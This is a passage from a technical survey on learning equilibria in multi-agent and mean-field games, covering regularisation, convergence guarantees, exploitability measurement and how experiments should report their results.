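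In the herding game, the plain iteration converges in one round, but which equilibrium it reaches depends on the starting p. From p = 0.6 everyone goes to place 1 and stays there, and from p = 0.4 everyone goes to place 2. This game has three equilibria, whereas the road game, where the iteration fails to converge, has only one.

The group can also reach the worse equilibrium. If the reward for a full group at place 2 were only 0.5, gathering there would still be an equilibrium, since an animal that went to place 1 alone would get 0. A group that started with everyone at place 2 would stay there.

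### What regularisation buys and costs

The usual way to obtain a contraction is to add the entropy bonus from the previous section, with the temperature now written τ. The softmax response then changes smoothly with the population, at a rate proportional to 1/τ, so a high enough temperature makes the whole map a contraction and leaves a single equilibrium.

In the road and herding games, the slope of the softmax response to a share p is at most 1/(2τ) in absolute value, so the map contracts when τ is above 1/2. However, softmax can also move the equilibrium. Suppose the roads are unequal, with a payoff of 1 − p on road 1 and 0.6 − (1 − p) on road 2. The true equilibrium is p = 0.7, where both roads have a payoff of 0.3. The table gives the softmax equilibria and their exploitability in the original game.

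| Temperature τ | Does the map contract? | Share on the better road | Exploitability | Herding game: equilibrium shares at place 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | No | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 |
| 0.1 | No | 0.67 | 0.02 | almost 0, 0.5, almost 1 |
| No regularisation | No | 0.70 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

In the road game, the bias vanishes as the temperature falls, but the contraction fails long before that. In the herding game, the only equilibrium at temperatures that guarantee convergence is the even split, where animals earn 0.75 on average instead of 1.

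Damping can replace a high temperature in making the iteration contract, but only if crowding lowers rewards. Guo and Laurière show that with two equal roads and τ = 0.1, the iteration contracts if the population moves less than a third of the way to its softmax response in each round. In the herding game at the same temperature, the response has slope +5 at the even split, so a damped step with fraction α has slope 1 + 4α. This is above 1 for every positive α, so the iteration moves away from the split and ends near one of the two gatherings.

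Akbaş and colleagues derive such a temperature threshold for games in which agents maximise their long-run average reward and both rewards and transitions may depend on the population. They also assume that some fixed share of every transition is the same for all of the agent's states and actions, and that this share exceeds the transitions' sensitivity to the population. Above the threshold, the equilibrium population is unique and the iteration converges to it geometrically. They also prove convergence for a version that learns the equilibrium from a simulator.

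One available condition for finite-horizon games requires regularisation that grows with the horizon. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) removes this dependence in continuous time when the discount rate is large enough. A high discount rate stops distant changes in the population from adding up, but it also makes agents care less about the future, so it changes the equilibrium beyond the effect of regularisation. The paper bounds the size of this additional change.

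### Hardness without structure

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that computing an approximate mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete when rewards and transitions are only assumed to be Lipschitz continuous in the population distribution. Finding a fixed point therefore remains difficult even after an infinite population replaces the many individual players.

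Suppose a mean-field game has one state and one decision, and the reward of each action is its average payoff in a fixed matrix game against a randomly chosen member of the population. A mean-field equilibrium is then a symmetric equilibrium of that two-player game. A standard construction turns any two-player matrix game into a symmetric one, so finding a mean-field equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game.

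*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) summarises the result as hardness for "most" mean-field games, but the result is a worst-case statement, like the other PPAD results.

### Many equilibria under weak monotonicity

Aydın and colleagues give a rate of convergence for games that may have infinitely many equilibria and need no regularisation. They make three assumptions:

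- The monotonicity sum, taken over all time steps, is at most zero for any two policies. It may equal zero for different policies, which is what allows several equilibria.
- Transitions do not depend on the population.
- Rewards change by at most L_r times the change in the distribution over states.

Without dependence of the transitions on the population, the flows that policies can generate form a convex set with flat sides. The algorithm moves through this set directly. In the ascent sign, each step is

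ν^(k+1) = nearest allowed flow to (1 − β_k)ν^k + β_kν^0 + α_k r(ν^k),

where r(ν^k) lists the rewards under the current flow and ν^0 is the starting flow. Without the term β_kν^0, this would be plain gradient learning, which can spiral outwards when the monotonicity sum is zero, as it did in matching pennies. The extra term pulls each step slightly back towards the start. The pull falls as 1/k and the step size as 1/√k.

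The flow reached at step T, rather than an average over steps, is then within O(1/√T) of satisfying the equilibrium condition. The constant is large. With ten states, five actions, ten rounds and L_r = 1, the bound implies an exploitability of at most 0.1 after about 250 billion steps, each of which requires solving a quadratic optimisation problem with 500 variables.

Aydın and colleagues also construct a game on which their algorithm is no faster than 1/√T. Agents choose one of two places and then lose reward in proportion to the crowd there. This is the road game in another form, with some irrelevant actions added at the end. Mirror descent with η = 1 halves the error in the road game at every step near the equilibrium, so the slow rate is due to the algorithm rather than the game.

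As in other monotone games, the equilibria form a convex set, and the algorithm converges to the one nearest to the starting flow. The designer can therefore predict which equilibrium the algorithm will reach from a given start, though it may not be the one with the highest reward. The herding game is outside this class because its equilibria, at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, are isolated.

### Equilibria as the minima of one function

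For games like the herding example, Guo, Hu and Zhang rewrite the search for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem in *MF-OMO* (2022). Their formulation needs neither contraction nor monotonicity. Its variables are a flow ν, a list y that encodes the value of each state at each time, and a list z ≥ 0 that says how much worse each action is than the best one. The objective adds up three errors:

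1. the squared error in the population's movement, which is zero if each distribution follows from the one before;
2. the squared error in the value equations, which is zero if every state's value equals the reward of an action, plus the expected value of the next state, plus that action's entry in z;
3. the sum of z times ν, which is zero if no agent takes an inferior action.

None of the three can be negative, and all are zero exactly at the equilibria, so the equilibria are the points where the objective is zero. A policy with exploitability ε corresponds to a point where the objective is at most ε.

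Because rewards and transitions depend on ν, the objective is generally not convex. Descent can stop at a local minimum with a positive value, which is not an equilibrium. Guo and Laurière therefore present a local convergence theorem. Every equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which projected gradient descent drives exploitability to zero, provided y and z are computed from the starting flow. If the equilibrium flow is isolated, descent converges to that flow. The theorem requires rewards and transitions with continuous second derivatives and a mild regularity condition on their form. It does not give a convergence rate or the size of the neighbourhood. When there are finitely many equilibria, suitable starting points can recover all of them, but choosing those points requires some idea of where the equilibria are.

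Descent on this objective also reaches different equilibria than learning does. In the herding game, with y and z set to their best values for each p, the objective becomes a function of p alone. It is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, with peaks of height 0.1 at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Descent from any share between the peaks (60% of all starts) leads to the even split, p = 1/2. A population of animals that respond to one another would leave that equilibrium after the smallest disturbance. Anyone using the method to predict behaviour must therefore check separately whether the equilibrium it finds is stable.

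If rewards are linear in ν and transitions do not depend on it, every equilibrium can be found by solving a finite number of linear programmes. At an equilibrium, each combination of state, action and time has either no agents or no loss, and each way of choosing between these two conditions for all combinations gives one linear programme. But with ten states, five actions and ten time steps, there are 2^500 programmes, or about 3 × 10^150.

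In *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (2024), Zeng and colleagues assume a structural condition that permits several equilibria. They prove finite-time guarantees for an algorithm that updates the policy, the value estimates and the estimated population in a single loop. The algorithm learns from one continuing sequence of observations and does not regularise the game.

### Learners who share policies over a network

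Most of these methods need a central computer that knows the game or can query a simulator at any population distribution. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games*, Benjamin and Abate (2023) instead let N agents learn during one uninterrupted run of the system. Each agent estimates the value of its actions from its own experience, updates its policy, and broadcasts the policy with a score to neighbours within some radius. It then keeps its own policy or adopts one it received, usually choosing one with a high score.

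Their theorems assume a regularised game with a unique equilibrium. They bound each agent's expected distance from the equilibrium policy, with an error term of order 1/√N. This bound lies between the bounds for a central learner and for agents who never communicate. In a fixed network where any two agents are at most five links apart, one round of communication closes about 20% of the gap between those two bounds, and five rounds close all of it.

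The parameters that the theorems prescribe make all three kinds of learning too slow to run, so the experiments depart from them in several ways:

- Agents store their experience and reuse it many times, which voids the guarantees.
- They hardly wait between samples, although the theory uses long waits to make samples nearly independent.
- They set the entropy bonus to zero. This removes the bias, but the equilibrium may no longer be unique.
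- They choose from all action probabilities instead of a restricted set that depends on constants of the game which no agent would know.
- The score is an estimate of the policy's return, whereas the theorem that compares the three bounds requires a score unrelated to the policy's quality.

Both test games reward coordination. In one, agents on a grid earn more by gathering but are not told where. In the other, they can visit any of several targets and earn more if others are at the same one. Agents without communication hardly learned to gather. Networked agents with one round of communication per update did far better, and they matched or sometimes beat the central learner except at the smallest radius.

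In the target game, agents with the smallest radius ended with about the same exploitability as agents without communication but a much higher return. Benjamin and Abate interpret this as communication helping agents find a preferable equilibrium. This is plausible because policies with higher estimated returns spread through the network, which is a form of equilibrium selection. However, their comparison theorem excludes the informative score, which is probably the departure that matters most. They also caution that exploitability has limited meaning in these games.

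If all agents share the goal of raising the average reward, the best policy need not be an equilibrium. With the two unequal roads, every driver earns 0.3 at the equilibrium p = 0.7. Sending 60% of drivers to the better road raises the average to 0.32, but those on the other road earn 0.2 and would want to switch. Mean-field control is the problem of finding the single policy that gives the highest average reward when everyone uses it. Benjamin and Abate (2025), in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, adapt their method to this problem by having agents estimate the average reward from their neighbours' reports. They prove that, in several classes of cooperative game, networked agents learn faster than both a central learner and agents who do not communicate, and their experiments support this.

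## How guarantees are worded and tested

Benjamin and Abate prove their theorems for games with one equilibrium but run their experiments on games that probably have several. Such gaps are easy to miss because "converges to a Nash equilibrium" can describe different results. Readers can distinguish these results by asking six questions.

### Six questions to ask of a convergence claim

1. What is the target? It may be a Nash equilibrium, a first-order stationary point, a softmax equilibrium of a modified game, or a distribution over profiles.
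2. From which starts? The theorem may cover every start, an unknown neighbourhood, or one prescribed start.
3. What converges? It may be the last iterate, the average, or some iterate that the theorem does not identify. In matching pennies the average can approach the equilibrium while the players circle it forever.
4. With what probability? A bound on the expected error allows a few runs to go badly wrong. A guarantee of 1 − δ may need smaller steps for each smaller δ.
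5. At what rate, and with which constants? The constants may contain the number of states or a power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.
6. Which equilibrium, if there are several?

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about policy gradient with softmax policies in Markov potential games. The first assumes that the policy parameters converge and concludes that the limit is a Nash policy. A deterministic policy needs infinite softmax parameters, so the assumption excludes both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt unless infinite limits count as convergence.

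The second theorem adds a penalty that keeps action probabilities away from zero, and it drops that assumption. It applies only when every player starts by choosing uniformly at random, a start that leads to hare in the Stag Hunt. It guarantees only that at least one iterate has exploitability at most ε. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of states and the square of the mismatch coefficient. For the same small game, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^12 steps, compared with 6 × 10^11 under Leonardos and colleagues' theorem.

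The table applies the six questions to theorems from earlier sections. "Certain" means the theorem assumes exact gradients or rewards, so chance plays no part.

| Theorem | Target | Starts | What converges | Probability | Rate | Which equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertikopoulos and Zhou, strictly monotone games | Nash | Any | Last iterate | 1 | None | The only one |
| Chandak and colleagues, co-coercive games | Nash | Any | Last iterate | 1 | log(t)/t^(1/3) for the expected ‖v‖² | Depends on start and noise |
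| Giannou and colleagues, stable policies | Nash policy | Unknown neighbourhood | Last iterate | At least 1 − δ | None from stability alone | The nearby one |
| Leonardos and colleagues, Markov potential games | ε-Nash policy | Any | Some iterate | Certain | O(1/ε²) steps | Unspecified |
| Chen and colleagues, with penalty | ε-Nash policy | Uniform policy | Some iterate | Certain | O(1/ε²) steps | Unspecified |
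| Hussain and colleagues, high temperature | Softmax equilibrium | Any | Last iterate, continuous time | Certain | None | The only one |
| Cai and colleagues, local deviations | Correlated outcome | Any | Record of play | Certain | O(1/ε²) rounds | No single profile |
| Aydın and colleagues, weakly monotone mean-field games | Mean-field equilibrium | Any | Last iterate | Certain | O(1/√T) | Nearest to the starting flow |
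| Guo and Laurière, MF-OMO | Mean-field equilibrium | Unknown neighbourhood | Last iterate | Certain | None | The nearby one, if isolated |

### Measuring exploitability exactly

Most experiments check only the first question, whether the learners ended at an equilibrium, and the standard measure is exploitability. It is based on how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other players' policies stay fixed. Papers combine these gains differently. The definition in the first section takes the largest gain, and NashConv is the sum over players. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) both define exploitability as the average gain, which is NashConv divided by the number of players. An average can hide one player's large gain, since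 with ten players an average of 0.01 allows one of them to gain 0.1.

In a matrix game, finding a best response only requires comparing the expected payoffs of a player's actions. Hidden information makes this harder, because a player must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it. Suppose the players of matching pennies move in turn and the first coin stays covered. At the equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by deviating, but a calculation that let it reply to heads and tails separately would wrongly find a gain of 1. An exact method therefore groups situations into information states, each containing those a player cannot tell apart.

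Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, made exploitability practical to compute for five games with 6 to 27 million information states. Leduc Hold'em, the poker game in which many earlier papers measured exploitability, has 936 information states. Their program represents a policy by the probabilities of each sequence of the player's own moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. It generates the payoff matrix piece by piece and never stores it whole. Multiplying by this matrix once gives the values of a player's sequences against the opponent's policy, and a backward pass then picks the best action at each information state. Computing a best response takes 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core machine.

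The study used the program to compare seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each policy change. The others included adaptations of algorithms with convergence guarantees, such as fictitious play. The games were a version of liar's dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

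For each algorithm and game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings with three seeds each, for 10 million steps per run. They then reran the best five settings with ten fresh seeds, because a setting picked for the best of 50 noisy scores tends to look better than it is. Across all algorithms and games, the first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750.

The generic policy gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. One of them reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in one game and 0.20 in another, where 1 is the worst possible score. PSRO, which repeatedly trains new best responses to mixtures of old ones, scored above 0.7 in four of the games with at least nine out of ten settings. Even the better methods remained far from equilibrium compared with a solver that stores the whole strategy as a table, which reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two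 games.

Rudolph and colleagues also suggest that PPO's poor reputation in such games likely comes from low default entropy bonuses. The best values in their tests were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular libraries run from 0 to 0.01. They caution that four of the five games resemble one another, and that they tested only the original version of some algorithms that now have dozens of variants.

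*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) used three of these games to test a PPO variant with less noisy gradient estimates. Over five seeds, the variant's exact exploitability was more than 15% below that of each of four tuned baselines. In full-size no-limit poker, Fan and Farina could only report match results. Their agent beat the program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, which they do not call a decisive win.

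The five benchmark games are two-player zero-sum games, where exploitability works unusually well as a measure of quality. These games have two properties that the Stag Hunt lacks. All equilibria of a given game have the same payoffs, and a player can use its part of any equilibrium regardless of which one the opponent plays. The learners can therefore guarantee themselves the same payoffs whichever equilibrium they reach.

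### When the best response is learned

Calculating exploitability exactly is infeasible in games such as no-limit poker, which has about 10^160 decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an opponent instead. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces a one-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied to it. Their opponent combines tree search with a neural network and samples the hidden cards from the distribution that the fixed policy implies.

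The result is only a lower bound because a trained opponent is only one possible deviation. Timbers and colleagues measured how much of the true value their method finds in cases where that value is known. A2C in the table is a standard policy gradient agent.

| Game | Policy under test | True NashConv | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
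| Leduc Hold'em | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc Hold'em | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Two-player Texas Hold'em | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| Two-player Texas Hold'em | Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

Because the share varies so much, these scores cannot safely rank policies with similar true values. The always-call policy, with a true value of 2.33, would appear better than a policy with a true value of 1.7 if the method found all of that 1.7. Changing the method does not remove the problem, since an older poker-specific search found 99% of the true value for always-call but only 65% for the random policy.

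The chess experiment shows that a failed search can be misleading. The trained opponent learned to beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 batches, but not the same agent after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still not strong, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, by contrast, the trained opponent beat an agent that won every game against two established programs. It did so by steering games into final positions that the agent wrongly evaluated as wins.

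A successful exploiter is much stronger evidence than a failed one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests in the fighting game Street Fighter, where PPO opponents trained against fixed policies won more than half their games against every algorithm tested, and 94% against policies from league training, in which agents train against a population of opponents. These results show that none of the tested policies was close to an equilibrium.

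Using several exploiters tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three responses with different algorithms, each on 50,000 simulated episodes, and keeps the one with the highest gain. It reports the result as a lower bound, which it calls "estimated exploitability". But the highest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the result may not be a true lower bound. Even if the true gain of all three responses were zero, the highest estimate would usually be positive. Measuring the chosen response again on fresh episodes removes this bias, as fresh seeds did in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

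A search that looks only for small deviations can miss a large one. At the lower peak of the two-peak game, an exploiter that starts from the current strategy and climbs the payoff gradient stays where it is and measures zero exploitability, although the true value is 0.50. Random restarts make this less likely. With starts drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, each attempt finds the higher peak about 52% of the time, so three attempts all miss it about 11% of the time. An exploiter with the same network structure as the learner also cannot find deviations that the network cannot represent.

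### What a score of zero leaves out

Even exact exploitability does not show which equilibrium the learners reached or whether they would stay there. All three equilibria of the Stag Hunt have zero exploitability, although the mixed one is unstable and the hare equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, compared with 4 for stag.

Exploitability is also a poor measure of progress during training, because it can rise while the players are moving towards an equilibrium. If both hunters start by choosing stag with probability 0.8, gradient learning takes them steadily to stag, but their exploitability first rises from 0.04 to 0.0625. If both start at 0.7, exploitability rises from 0.14 to 0.56 before falling to zero at hare.

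### Eigenvalues, returns and pass rates

If v is zero at a profile and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian J there has a negative real part, gradient learning with small steps returns to that profile after a small disturbance. This eigenvalue test does not work at the boundary. In the Stag Hunt, J has eigenvalues 4 and −4 at all three equilibria, yet both corners attract nearby play. At a corner, the test is whether each player's gradient points strictly out of the allowed set. A profile can also attract nearby play without being an equilibrium, as in the zero-sum example with eigenvalues −0.5 ± 1.3i.

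For neural networks the full matrix is usually too large to compute, since a million weights give 10^12 entries. A practical substitute is to disturb the trained policies slightly, resume training, and see whether they return to the same point. Several disturbances are necessary, because an unstable point can still attract policies from some directions.

Average return is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In the two-firm market, each firm earns 18 if both produce 3 units and 16 at the equilibrium, so a higher return can mean that the learners are further from equilibrium. Averaging over runs can also give a payoff that no hunter received, such as 3.5 when half the Stag Hunt runs end at stag and half at hare. Shcherbinin and colleagues similarly criticize research on opponent shaping because most papers report final returns without showing which basin the learners entered. In their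 own Overcooked test, one run out of 25 produced nearly all of the best method's average return.

The price of anarchy is more informative when the goal is a good joint outcome. Chen and colleagues compute it for individual learned policies, which requires knowing or estimating the best total that any joint policy achieves. Finding that total can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

Some studies reduce their results to a pass rate. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) averages the strategies over the last fifth of each run and counts the run as a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise its payoff by more than 5%. The averaging can mislead because play that cycles around the equilibrium of matching pennies can pass. The 5% threshold can also mislead because it is relative, so the result depends on the zero point of the payoffs. When both hunters choose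 stag with probability 3/8, each earns 2.44 and could earn 3 by always hunting hare, so the profile fails. If everyone received 10 extra points whatever they did, the incentives would be the same, but the gain from switching to hare would be only 4.5% and the profile would pass.

### Sweeps over starts

The most direct way to find out which equilibrium a method reaches is to run it from many starting points and count the outcomes. Guo and Laurière do this for the MF-OMO objective, using a herding game with five places and ten time steps. Gathering at any of the first three places earns a reward of 1.5, and the other two places have random rewards between 0 and 1. For each of the three equally good gatherings and each of four radii, they draw 20 random starts within that distance of the equilibrium and run 400 steps of a gradient method. They report the share of runs that ended closest to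 that equilibrium.

| Radius of starts | Target: place 1 | Target: place 2 | Target: place 3 | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% | 37% |

At radius 1.0, the method found the targeted equilibrium about as often as a random choice among the three would. Even at radius 0.05, 17 of the 60 runs ended closer to a different equilibrium. These results are consistent with the local convergence theorem, which does not specify the size of the neighbourhood, but they show that the neighbourhood can be small. An exploitability test would not have detected that runs were ending closer to other equilibria, because normalised exploitability fell below 0.001 in 235 of the 240 runs.

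With only 20 runs, an observed 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. Also, a run counts towards whichever of the three gatherings is closest to where it ended, so a group that settled at an even split between two places would still count as reaching one of them.

Older experiments varied the number of equilibria. In Nash Q-learning, two agents estimate the value of every joint action in every state, and each update assumes that play in the next state will be a Nash equilibrium of the current estimates. If there are several such equilibria and the agents assume different ones, they learn values that no play produces. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) prove convergence under restrictions on the matrix games defined by these estimates, and test the method on two grid games that violate those restrictions.

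In the first grid game, the players have different goal positions and all equilibria have the same values. Learning converged consistently. In the second, the players share a goal and there are three different sets of equilibrium values. Learning sometimes failed, and Hu and Wellman reported a 79% success rate, according to *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020). This fits the idea that competing equilibria cause the failures, but with only two games, the shared goal could matter for other reasons.

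*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) breaks down runs by outcome for a two-player game with one pure and one mixed equilibrium. Nash Q-learning kept oscillating or ended at a non-equilibrium in 95% of runs, while the paper's own algorithm never did. This is more useful than an average score because it separates runs that reached different equilibria from runs that reached none.

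Changing the random seed often varies the starting policies very little, because newly initialised policy networks tend to choose all actions with nearly equal probability. In the Stag Hunt, every run that begins near (0.5, 0.5) and learns with exact gradients ends at hare, so an experimenter who ran ten seeds might conclude that the game has one equilibrium. Even if the starts were drawn uniformly from the square, there would be a 26% chance that none of 10 runs reached stag, and a 7% chance that none of 20 did.

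### What an experiment should report

When nobody has proved that the equilibrium is unique, readers need the following, in addition to a learning curve and a final score, to judge what a method reached and how reliably it got there.

- How the experimenters chose the starting policies, separately from the random seeds, and whether the starts cover the strategy space or cluster around one point.
- The number of runs that ended at each distinct outcome, with cycles and unfinished runs as outcomes of their own. Two runs belong to the same outcome if their policies agree wherever play actually goes, so similar returns are not enough to group them.
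- Each player's gain from deviating, the payoff scale, and whether the figure is exact or a lower bound. For a lower bound, the report should describe the exploiter's algorithm, training budget and starting points, and how much it finds on a policy whose exploitability is known.
- Each player's payoff at every outcome, next to the best joint payoff known for the game.
- Whether the learners return after a small joint disturbance. Disturbing one player at a time is not enough, since at the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt each hunter alone is indifferent.
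- Whether the scores belong to the last policy, an average, or the best checkpoint. Someone who deploys the last policy cannot rely on the score of a checkpoint that the experimenters picked afterwards.
- The tuning procedure, with final scores from seeds that played no part in it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds released code and documented preprocessing, because small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges at all.
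- Every departure from the assumptions of the theorem that the paper cites, such as a constant step size where the proof needs shrinking ones, or an entropy bonus of zero where the proof needs a large one.
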